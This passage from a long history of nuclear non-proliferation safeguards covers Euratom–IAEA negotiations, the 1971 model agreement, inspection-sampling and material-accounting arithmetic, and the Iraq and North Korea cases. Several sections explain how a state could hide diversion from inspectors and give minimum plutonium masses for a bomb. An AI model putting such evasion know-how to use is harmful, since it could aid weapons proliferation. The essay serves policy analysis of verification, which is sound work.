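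It is hard to say how much of the dispute was about inspectors. The American arms control agency concluded in December 1967 that most of its difficulties with allies came from the permanent ban on acquiring weapons. Franz Josef Strauss, by then finance minister, threatened to resign if his government signed, which fits that conclusion. But Brandt was willing to renounce the bomb and still fought for Euratom, and his government ratified once it had an inspection agreement it liked. The objections to the IAEA were therefore more than a pretext, at least for his part of the coalition.

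### Why Moscow insisted

The Soviet government had opposed Euratom since before it existed. In March 1957 it said publicly that West Germany would use the organisation to get materials for its own atomic weapons. Ten years later, when the Americans proposed that Euratom inspect its own members, Soviet diplomats called this self-inspection.

In September 1966, a Soviet official told Glenn Seaborg of the US Atomic Energy Commission that West Germany was the main concern, and that if it accepted the IAEA, the Soviet Union would have to see that Eastern Europe did the same. After the conversation, Seaborg was convinced that the Soviet Union would agree to compulsory safeguards as long as it did not have to admit inspectors itself and Euratom was not given equal standing.

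Moscow had a weak case on equal treatment, since it would not open even its civil reactors to inspectors, but its argument on verification was stronger. Dean Rusk said he had no doubt that Euratom's safeguards worked, but he did not know how to convince 120 other countries of that. Any other group of friendly states could also claim the right to inspect itself, and Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, warned of a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

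Soviet officials reasoned, however, that France, Belgium and the Netherlands, all Euratom members, did not want a German bomb either and would have an interest in watching West German plants. That made it easier for Moscow to let Euratom keep some of the inspection work.

### Bookkeepers and auditors

Adrian Fisher of the American arms control agency suggested that Euratom and the IAEA divide the work as a company's bookkeepers and outside auditors do. Euratom would keep the accounts, and the IAEA would check them from time to time. Some experts from Euratom countries were interested in the idea, and others opposed it.

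In March 1967 the Americans proposed a version of this idea in writing. Euratom's inspectors would carry on while the IAEA verified that their system worked. If the two organisations had not agreed on how to do this within three years, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. Critics in Western Europe called the deadline a guillotine. The IAEA would have gained full control just by waiting, so the deadline would have put pressure on Euratom to reach an agreement. Brandt thought the proposal acceptable, but his coalition rejected it.

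By now Bunn and a colleague, Culver Gleysteen, were under orders not to change their positions, and so were their Soviet counterparts in Geneva, Roland Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov. The four kept talking anyway, on walks and on a boat on the lake. During a trip up a mountain above Montreux, Timerbaev proposed letting states accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then negotiate with the IAEA as a group, though the treaty would not mention Euratom. How much the IAEA could check would be left to that later negotiation.

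Bunn wrote a draft around this phrase, drawing on the auditor idea, earlier American texts, the IAEA's existing rules and the safeguards clause of a new treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. The Soviet pair asked for changes, and the group settled on a text that neither side had authority to propose. So each delegation reported it to its capital as the other side's draft. Officials who would have stopped their own delegation from offering the text could now consider it as a concession from the other side.

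William Foster, the head of the American delegation, told Rusk the truth. Hardly anyone else knew, and the trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow called the text the "Roshchin plan", after the chief Soviet delegate, and Gromyko called it the "Foster plan". The U.S. Department of State's secret history records the text as a compromise that Alexei Roshchin offered on 1 September 1967. Bunn and Timerbaev, who were on opposite sides of the negotiations, give matching accounts, though Timerbaev takes part of his from an earlier book by Bunn.

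### From "IAEA safeguards" to "an agreement to be negotiated"

The West German government called the new text a considerable step backward. The text said that non-nuclear-weapon states would "accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", and Bonn took this to mean that Euratom could negotiate only about how the IAEA's system would apply, not about keeping its own. In October the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on a list of principles. They wanted safeguards on material rather than plants, an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA based on verifying Euratom's system, no interruption of fuel supplies in the meantime, and no deadline that would weaken Euratom's bargaining position.

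| Date | Proposal | Inspection in Euratom countries |
|---|---|---|
| August 1965, American | Cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards | Euratom could go on alone |
| November 1966, Soviet | Accept IAEA inspection | The IAEA takes over |
| March 1967, American | The IAEA verifies Euratom's system, with a three-year limit | The IAEA takes over if talks fail |
| September 1967, Geneva group | Accept IAEA safeguards, alone or together with other states | The two organisations negotiate how the IAEA's safeguards apply |
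| January 1968, final | Accept safeguards as set out in an agreement to be negotiated with the IAEA | The two organisations negotiate, with more room for Euratom's own system |

The Americans spent most of the autumn on the change in the last row, though it looks small. Fisher thought Bonn wanted "verification" to mean that no IAEA inspector would ever enter a Euratom country, and he urged Rusk to refuse. If Western Europe rejected all outside inspection, he argued, the United States could hardly ask the Soviet Union to accept any, for example under a ban on making more fissile material. American diplomats meanwhile assured Moscow that the IAEA would do more than read Euratom's paperwork.

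In December Philip Farley of the State Department proposed replacing Article III with a general appeal for safeguards, because inspectors would see only the plants a state declared and would miss a secret programme. The arms control agency replied that rivals such as Egypt and Israel needed inspection to calm their suspicions of each other, and that suspicion was one of the main reasons states wanted the bomb. Farley was right about what inspectors would miss, but an appeal would not have opened even the declared plants to them. On 18 January 1968 the superpowers presented a complete treaty that included Article III.

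Under the article's final text, safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including plants it has built without foreign help. All parties must also require safeguards on the nuclear material and specialised equipment they export to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful use. The Soviet side gave up a sentence that extended the procedures to facilities themselves, because a reactor with fuel inside would come under inspection anyway. Japanese and European firms had feared that the sentence would let inspectors go anywhere in a plant, when they only needed to follow the material.

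The treaty required safeguards only on peaceful nuclear activities, so a non-nuclear-weapon state could keep some nuclear material away from inspectors by putting it to a military use other than explosives. The American government said publicly in 1968 that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a weapon under the treaty, and that safeguards would not cover its fuel.

### The American and British offers

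On 2 December 1967, with the allies' talks stalled, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Brandt called Johnson's offer a significant step towards equality, and the Italian president welcomed it. Canada had said in September that it would reconsider its own complaints about discrimination if the United States and Britain made such a promise.

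The offers dealt with the commercial complaint. If IAEA inspectors could inspect an American reactor or fuel factory, an American firm would face the same paperwork and the same risk of losing secrets as its West German rival. American officials told Japan that American industry would not object.

The offers did not limit weapons, and neither had the earlier inspections at the Yankee reactor. The United States decided which of its plants to exclude from inspection. The Soviet Union offered nothing, and France would not sign the treaty. The promises became binding only after West Germany and Japan had ratified the treaty, with the British agreement with the IAEA entering into force in 1978 and the American one in 1980.

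### Signing without ratifying

A state that signs a treaty isn't bound by all its terms until it ratifies, so Article III's deadline for concluding an agreement with the IAEA doesn't apply to a state that has only signed. When Foster sent the Geneva text home in September 1967, he pointed out that Euratom's members could start talks at once and withhold ratification "if negotiations became sticky". Fisher thought Rusk could tell Brandt that this was legally sound, though Washington could not recommend it.

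West Germany also wanted to settle its worries about American protection first. Its diplomats noticed that members could leave NATO from 1969, while the NPT would last at least 25 years. The country might therefore lose American protection while the NPT still barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons of its own. The diplomats asked Johnson for a solemn declaration that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe. The American government offered to reaffirm its NATO commitments when the NPT was signed. It also said that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT.

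Bonn also cared about the status of East Germany, which it did not recognise. East Germany had offered to accept IAEA inspectors in return for membership of the Agency. Bonn said it would rather have no inspections there than see East Germany join.

Brandt became Chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed the treaty the next month. By then all five non-nuclear Euratom members had signed, and they had said they would ratify only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Bunn thinks this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom while governments were writing the IAEA's general inspection rules, which the Agency's Board approved in 1971.

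Euratom could not open its own talks with the IAEA without French consent, and in return France demanded an exemption from Euratom's inspections. It argued that the IAEA would now influence those inspections and so would indirectly be inspecting France. West German officials had warned in 1967 that France might escape inspection in some such way. Talks finally began in November 1971, and after seven rounds the two sides had a text in July 1972. They signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, together with the five governments and two new members, Denmark and Ireland.

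### How two inspectorates share a plant

Fischer wrote in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that the agreement brought more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards. In the arrangement he described, plant operators report to Euratom, which checks the figures and sends them to the IAEA every month. The two organisations examine the design of each plant together. IAEA inspectors join some of Euratom's inspections, and they just observe the Euratom team if that is enough for their purposes.

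In plants that handle liquids, gases or powders, the IAEA relies on samples. Euratom takes samples to check the operator's measurements, and the IAEA takes duplicates of some of them to analyse itself. If Euratom takes 100 samples and reports false results for 10, the IAEA has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones by picking 20 at random. It therefore gets a fairly strong check for a fifth of the laboratory work. The choice must be random, because anyone who knew beforehand which samples the IAEA would copy could falsify the rest.

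The agreement fixes a method for calculating how many days each organisation's inspectors will spend at a plant. The IAEA's lower number of days applies only as long as Euratom meets its obligations under the agreement. A confidential document for each plant sets out where inspectors go and what they do there, which gave firms some protection for their secrets.

Both sides got most of what they had asked for. Euratom survived, and operators mostly dealt with inspectors they already knew. Moscow got an outside body with its own access and measurements, so Western Europe was no longer left to inspect itself. Bonn had to accept regular inspections of its plants by the IAEA, whose inspectors it had spent two years trying to keep out. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified the treaty together in May 1975, and the agreement entered into force in February 1977.

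### Japan asks for the same terms

Japan had accepted IAEA inspectors since its first purchase of uranium through the Agency, so it could not object to them in principle. In November 1967 its officials told an American team that they had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons, but that a treaty that obstructed Japanese research would be unbearable. They asked whether it would ban fast breeder reactors. The Americans said no, and in March 1968 they defined a nuclear explosive in writing as a device that releases a large amount of energy within microseconds from a very compact source. A reactor is not designed to do this, even if an accident makes it release energy suddenly.

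The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012) reports from declassified documents that in 1969 Japan argued that inspection should bind the nuclear powers as well. The United States resisted strongly, and Japan asked to be treated like Euratom instead. A handbook from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, reproduces the expectations Japan listed when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970. Japan expected inspectors to work at key points of the fuel cycle, rely on national control systems as far as possible, protect industrial secrets and keep costs reasonable. It also expected suppliers not to refuse it peaceful technology just because it could also be used to make weapons.

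The 1971 rules met most of these wishes, and Japan's later safeguards agreement with the IAEA gives its national system of control a role. But Japan did not ratify the NPT until June 1976, because the governing Liberal Democratic Party was split. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* introduces 27 diplomatic documents on this internal struggle. In 1973 the American government wanted a joint statement by President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka to include a promise of ratification. According to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), Japanese officials refused because appearing to give in to pressure would make ratification harder. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and Canada, both important nuclear suppliers, pressed Japan harder to ratify.

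### Giving up the bomb with and without an ally

A 1955 law already limited Japan's use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. NTI's *Sixty Years After Nuclear Devastation* also describes Japan's policy of not making or possessing nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. Public feeling after Hiroshima and Nagasaki made that policy popular. Japan also depended on imported fuel and American protection. Before the final vote, party leaders wanted to be able to point to new talks with Washington about the security treaty. Some politicians still disliked losing freedom of action, but supporters of ratification could answer that Japan could leave the NPT on three months' notice.

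Sweden had come closer to a bomb than Japan or West Germany, and as a neutral country it had no alliance to rely on, though some of its leaders privately expected American help in a war. Its military leaders had asked for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, while scientists at its defence research institute studied how to make them. The governing Social Democrats were deeply split and kept postponing the decision. Many officers came to believe that the money would have to come from the air force and army budgets. They also feared that a few Swedish bombs would attract a Soviet nuclear attack without being enough to deter one. By the mid-1960s the project had little support left.

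Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970, years before West Germany and Japan did. Like them, it disliked the unequal terms. Myrdal argued for a single system of safeguards for nuclear activities in all countries, and Sweden proposed requiring safeguards on all nuclear exports, including those to the nuclear powers. The superpowers refused, but Sweden joined anyway. Its leaders had mostly decided against the bomb on military and political grounds before the treaty was finished, so they gave up less by joining than governments where powerful politicians still wanted to keep the option. West Germany and Japan had more to bargain with because the superpowers badly wanted them to ratify, and both used the delay to get inspections they could accept.

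## The inspection rules of 1971 and how much checking they allow

When the NPT entered into force in March 1970, the rules that West Germany and Japan were waiting for did not yet exist. The IAEA's existing system, INFCIRC/66, covered particular reactors and shipments, while the treaty called for safeguards on all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. In April 1970 the Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to draft a model agreement. The committee's 40 to 50 delegations met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved the last of its three reports on 20 April 1971.

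The delegations began with very different aims, writes Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative, in *Safeguards*, a set of articles by five participants. Countries that had ratified the treaty but had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result because the treaty set deadlines. Countries with large nuclear industries were holding back ratification and wanted the committee to take account of newer techniques. Those among them outside Euratom also wanted terms as good as Euratom's. Countries that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying, and some developing countries sided with them.

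Peter Kelly, a British delegate, recalled that informal talks in the lounge and nearby restaurants solved many of the hardest problems. At the end the delegates sang a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!". But Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wrote that participants did not always understand the text in the same way, partly for lack of time, and that it left a great deal to later arrangements with each state.

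The IAEA published the text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), but most people call it INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. States have little room to change the terms. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) notes that the agreements in that region differed only in clauses such as those on finance and entry into force. The study also shows how much wider the new system was than the one it replaced. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, while Israel, which had not joined, had one small research reactor and some American heavy water under safeguards, but not its larger reactor in the Negev desert.

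### One set of accounts for the country

The government's first duty is to run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. The rules do not cover uranium ore, and the full procedures start only when the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so a country that only mines has almost nothing to show inspectors. On request, the IAEA also exempts small amounts, up to 1 kg of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium per country. A government that wants to use material for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, must report the total amount, but the IAEA has no right to approve the use or to learn military secrets about it.

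The state lists all its material in a first report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It also describes the design of each plant. If a design is especially sensitive, the IAEA must be ready to study it on the state's premises.

To account for nuclear material, the IAEA uses the designs of plants to divide them into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure all the material that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A state can ask for a separate area around a process that contains a commercial secret, so that inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out without examining the process itself.

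The government reports changes in each area every month. From time to time the operator also measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then finds 117 kg. The books show 120 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of fuel rods, this difference should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or a loss. A plant that processes liquids or powders will normally have a small difference.

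Inspectors must make full use of the national accounts and avoid repeating that work, but they also take their own measurements. Myron Kratzer, who took part for the United States, considered both essential. If the IAEA had kept the accounts itself, it would have needed far more staff and intruded further into the plants. But it could not conclude that nothing was missing just because the inspected party said so. The committee had in effect extended to every country the division between bookkeepers and auditors that American officials first suggested for Euratom.

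### Where inspectors may go

| Inspection | Purpose | Access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the first report and later changes, and material entering or leaving the country | Places where the first report or related inspections show nuclear material, and places of shipment | One week, or 24 hours for imports and exports |
| Routine | Compare reports with records, and both with the material | Agreed strategic points and the records | 24 hours for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5 per cent, outside reactors; otherwise one week; some visits without notice |
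| Special | Follow up a reported loss, or information that the IAEA finds inadequate | Additional places and information, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consulting the state |

Strategic points are the places in a plant that together let inspectors get and check the information they need. Examples are a weighing station and the door of a store. Kratzer wrote that the Agency selects these points, while Ungerer wrote that it defines them jointly with the state. Ungerer's version is closer to how the system works, because the two sides negotiate the arrangement that puts the points into effect. The model agreement therefore covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material but opens only parts of its declared plants to routine visits. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues partly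 blame this limit for the failure to detect Iraq's secret programme.

A state can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, though the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board. The state can also send its own officials with the inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff. I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor on the Board, praised these procedures for taking full account of the sovereign rights of states.

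Seals and cameras reduce the number of visits inspectors need to make. If an inspector has measured a container and finds its seal intact a month later, the earlier measurement is still valid. Imai hoped that such methods, together with statistics, would do much of the checking. He thought safeguards had to "detect and thereby deter" but did not need to catch a state in the act. He also thought that occasional visits by people might not be the most reliable source of information.

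Enrichment plants were hard to inspect because of their commercial secrets. In the early 1980s West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a method that let inspectors into the centrifuge halls with some element of surprise while protecting the operator's designs. Citing the physicist Marvin Miller, Cochran (2005) writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA still could not verify how much a centrifuge plant could produce. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, wait for the inspectors to finish their monthly visit, and then enrich undeclared uranium.

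### When the accounts do not balance

A state must report without delay if it thinks it may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if a change to a container or building has made theft possible. The IAEA can ask for explanations. If it finds them inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and needs the state's consent for additional access. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it at once, even while the two sides are arguing over what their agreement means.

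The Board can then report the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly under Article XII of the Statute. It does not need proof of a bomb programme, because INFCIRC/153 allows a report if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that keeps inspectors out cannot defend itself by citing the lack of evidence against it, and it cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

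The Board can still choose whether to report the state, after giving it every reasonable opportunity to reassure the other members. The governors represent governments, some of which may be friendly to the state.

### How much material, and how soon

The system's formal aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The committee did not put numbers on "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran, a group of technical advisers to the IAEA proposed numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

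The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes material that would be lost in making the bomb. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary plants, practised with dummy material and prepared every other part of the weapon. The detection goals below come from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary that Cochran quotes, and the other figures come from the 2022 edition.

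| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Metal of uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

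The goals imply that inspectors should check a store of separated plutonium about once a month and a pond of used fuel about once every three months. Cochran adds that inspectors came less often in practice, because the IAEA lacked money and some member states resisted.

### A ceiling on inspectors' time

Industrial states wanted to know in advance how much inspection they were accepting, so the committee set maximums in person-days. One person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum for routine inspections is

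30 × √E person-days

where E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms, the unit from INFCIRC/66. For plutonium these are ordinary kilograms, so a plant with 400 kg has a maximum of 30 × 20 = 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors to be there on 300 days of the year.

Because the maximum inspection time rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, a plant with four times as much plutonium can get only twice as much inspection. When the amount rises from 400 kg to 1,600 kg, the maximum rises from 600 to 1,200 person-days, but the maximum per kilogram falls from 1.5 person-days to 0.75. For plants with up to 225 effective kilograms, the committee set the maximum at 450 person-days.

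| Type of plant | Yearly maximum in person-days | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 |
| Plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, but at least 450 | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 |
| Other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E | Factory handling 500 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium a year (E = 450): 280 |

Any plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year.

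The inspection ceiling is generous where the danger is greatest. Keeping one inspector in a plant around the clock takes 1,095 person-days a year, and the formula allows that at about 1,330 kg of plutonium or more. Kratzer also expected inspectors to have continuous access to commercial reprocessing plants. The new rules limited inspections much more tightly at reactors. INFCIRC/66 had given inspectors access to the largest reactors at all times, but under the new rules a reactor of any size adds 50 person-days a year to the country's allowance, or roughly two inspectors for two days a month. That is reasonable because reactor fuel comes in countable pieces that a camera can watch.

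The IAEA can combine the allowances for all plants of one type in a country and spend more time at some than at others, although the state may object to "undue concentration". Special inspections do not count towards the ceiling. But the IAEA must also keep routine inspections to the minimum that works, and do fewer where the national accounts are reliable. Imai wondered whether the committee would have written these paragraphs differently with more time.

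### Checking 21 cans out of 100

Inspectors rarely measure everything. As with Euratom's measurements, they pick a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has emptied ten of them, which gives it 8 kg, one significant quantity. The IAEA calculates how many cans to check with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cans, β is the risk inspectors accept of missing the theft, and D is the number of cans a thief must empty to get a significant quantity. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1, and n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 20.6, which inspectors round up to 21. The formula is approximate and errs slightly on the safe side. The exact chance that 21 randomly chosen cans include at least one empty one is about 92 per cent.

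The IAEA commonly uses three levels of assurance. In this store, inspectors would have to check 3 cans for a 20 per cent chance of detecting a theft, 7 for a 50 per cent chance and 21 for a 90 per cent chance. To be certain, they would have to check 91. Accepting a one in ten risk of missing a theft therefore saves the operator 70 measurements, and a government planning a theft would still have to expect to be caught.

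The chance of detection depends on how the state steals the plutonium. If it empties one can, inspectors who check 21 have a 21 per cent chance of finding it, but the state gets only a tenth of a significant quantity. If it takes a tenth of the plutonium from every can, it again collects 8 kg, and every can the inspectors check is 10 per cent short. A quick radiation test may not reveal a shortage that small, so the IAEA combines simple tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

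### A shortage smaller than the error

Sampling works less well in a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes. The IAEA expects such plants to balance their plutonium accounts with an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of used fuel from light water reactors, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

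The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of how far measurement error typically moves the result from the true value. Suppose the IAEA raises an alarm only when more than 160 kg, or two standard deviations, is unaccounted for. Measurement error alone would then cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of years. If the state stole 8 kg in a year, the chance of an alarm would rise only to about 3 per cent. If it stole 80 kg, the chance would be 16 per cent. The chance would reach 90 per cent only if the state stole about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's measure.

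Taking stock more often helps, because about 670 kg passes through the plant in a month, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, less than a significant quantity. But it also means more work for the operator, who may have to estimate the material still inside the equipment. Nor does it remove systematic errors. A scale that reads slightly low will do so every month, and someone can use that error to hide small thefts over a long period.

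Cochran concluded that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. That conclusion is too strong if it ignores the cameras, seals and resident inspectors that the state would also have to get past. Still, the arithmetic makes it hard to accept Bailey and colleagues' judgement that secret diversion from inspected plants is close to impossible, because the accounts alone cannot support that judgement for a plant of this size. INFCIRC/153 sets no limit on the size of a plant, and it requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development. Governments that accepted large reprocessing plants also accepted that the accounts could not rule out the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium.

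### Whether the thresholds are too high

Cochran, drawing partly on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, considers the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and would reduce them to about an eighth of their present values. The NRDC estimates that a builder with little skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, and a highly skilled one 3 kg. For an explosion equal to 1,000 tons, the estimates are 3 kg and 1 kg.

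He also points to an inconsistency in the figures for uranium. About 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into nearly 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which counts as about three significant quantities.

The IAEA still used the same values in 2022. Its glossary answers part of the criticism by explaining that they allow for losses in production and are not critical masses. That makes 8 kg plausible for a beginner who puts 6 kg into a bomb and loses the rest. But the IAEA defines the value as the amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be *excluded*, and if the NRDC's estimates are even roughly right, a competent builder could make one with much less.

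Lower thresholds would make inspection much more demanding. With a significant quantity of 1 kg, a thief would need to empty only two of the 100 cans, and inspectors would have to check 69 of them instead of 21 for the same 90 per cent assurance. In the large reprocessing plant, the uncertainty of 80 kg would equal 80 significant quantities instead of ten. The plant's accounts would be no more accurate, but the new figure would be a truer measure of the risk.

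Cochran's objection to the detection times is harder to answer. He accepts that a state could make bomb parts from metal in 7 to 10 days, since Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the detection goal for that metal is a month, so inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive after the state had finished the parts. Even daily visits would not solve the problem, because the IAEA's staff would need time to write a report, the Board to consider it and other governments to respond. They would have one to three months if the plutonium were still inside used fuel, unless the state already had a reprocessing plant.

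## Where inspection failed and was widened

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. It had not joined the NPT, so it broke no comprehensive safeguards agreement. The plutonium came from CIRUS, the Canadian reactor, and India had separated it in its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay. IAEA inspectors had no right to enter either site. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise to Canada. The NPT's drafters had rejected the distinction between peaceful nuclear explosives and weapons, but India's 1956 agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful". In 1971 the Canadian Prime Minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi that his government would reconsider its nuclear aid if India used Canadian material in a test. Canada suspended the aid within days of the explosion.

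### Rules for exporters

The NPT allowed its parties to export specialised nuclear equipment only under safeguards, but it did not list that equipment. A committee led by a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, began drawing up a list in 1971 and published it in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list, because selling anything on it triggered safeguards. France, which had joined neither the treaty nor the committee, was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology.

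That year seven exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under their guidelines, published in 1978, sellers were to get the buyer's promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive, which closed the gap India had used. Sellers were also to require IAEA safeguards on the goods and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Both French sales fell through under American pressure. Exporters now had the common rule they had lacked when South Africa undercut Canada's uranium price in 1963.

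The rule still covered only the goods sold, so until 1992 a state could buy an inspected reactor from most members of the group and run an uninspected one beside it. That year the group made safeguards on all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear material a condition of sale. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's founding. In return, India put some of its civil reactors under safeguards but kept inspectors out of its military ones.

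The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own export law. A determined buyer could get around them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. He bought parts from European firms and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Developing countries objected that a group of sellers was restricting the trade that Article IV of the NPT had promised them.

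### What Iraq hid next door

Iraq had joined the NPT and declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors checked the highly enriched uranium in the fuel about twice a year and found it in place each time. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

They relied mainly on a method that the Manhattan Project had used. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and because uranium-235 is slightly lighter, its path curves more tightly, so a collector can catch it separately. The radii of the two paths differ by only 0.6 per cent. Iraq built a production plant for this at Tarmiya and started a second at Ash Sharqat. It was also working on centrifuges and designing a weapon.

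After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September a team seized documents about the weapons programme, and Iraqi officials held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

Rosenthal and colleagues concede that the IAEA could have used its powers better, but they place most of the blame on the 1971 rules, which limited access and gave inspectors little information about anything outside the declared facilities. Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but it had no duty to report magnets or centrifuge parts, since these were not nuclear material. It also did not have to describe a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could have built most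 of the Tarmiya plant without breaking a rule.

The declared fuel was also a danger. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make one bomb. Inspectors found the fuel still in place that November and were not due back for months. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991. If Iraq had finished between two visits, inspectors would have discovered the diversion too late to prevent the bomb. Cochran later criticised the detection goals for this weakness.

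### What the dust showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon with cloth and sent the cloth to laboratories. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the separation:

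americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. Particles from a single separation should all give the same age, but the North Korean samples gave several, indicating that the plant had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The analysis could not establish whether North Korea had a few more grams or enough for a bomb.

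American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared reprocessing waste. This waste could have helped to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to make a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, ten months after the first inspection. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

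North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. It left the treaty the next month and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors caught the false declaration almost at once, though North Korea had already separated the plutonium it concerned. They gave other governments thirteen years' warning before the test, and those governments used it to secure a delay of about eight years.

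### The Additional Protocol

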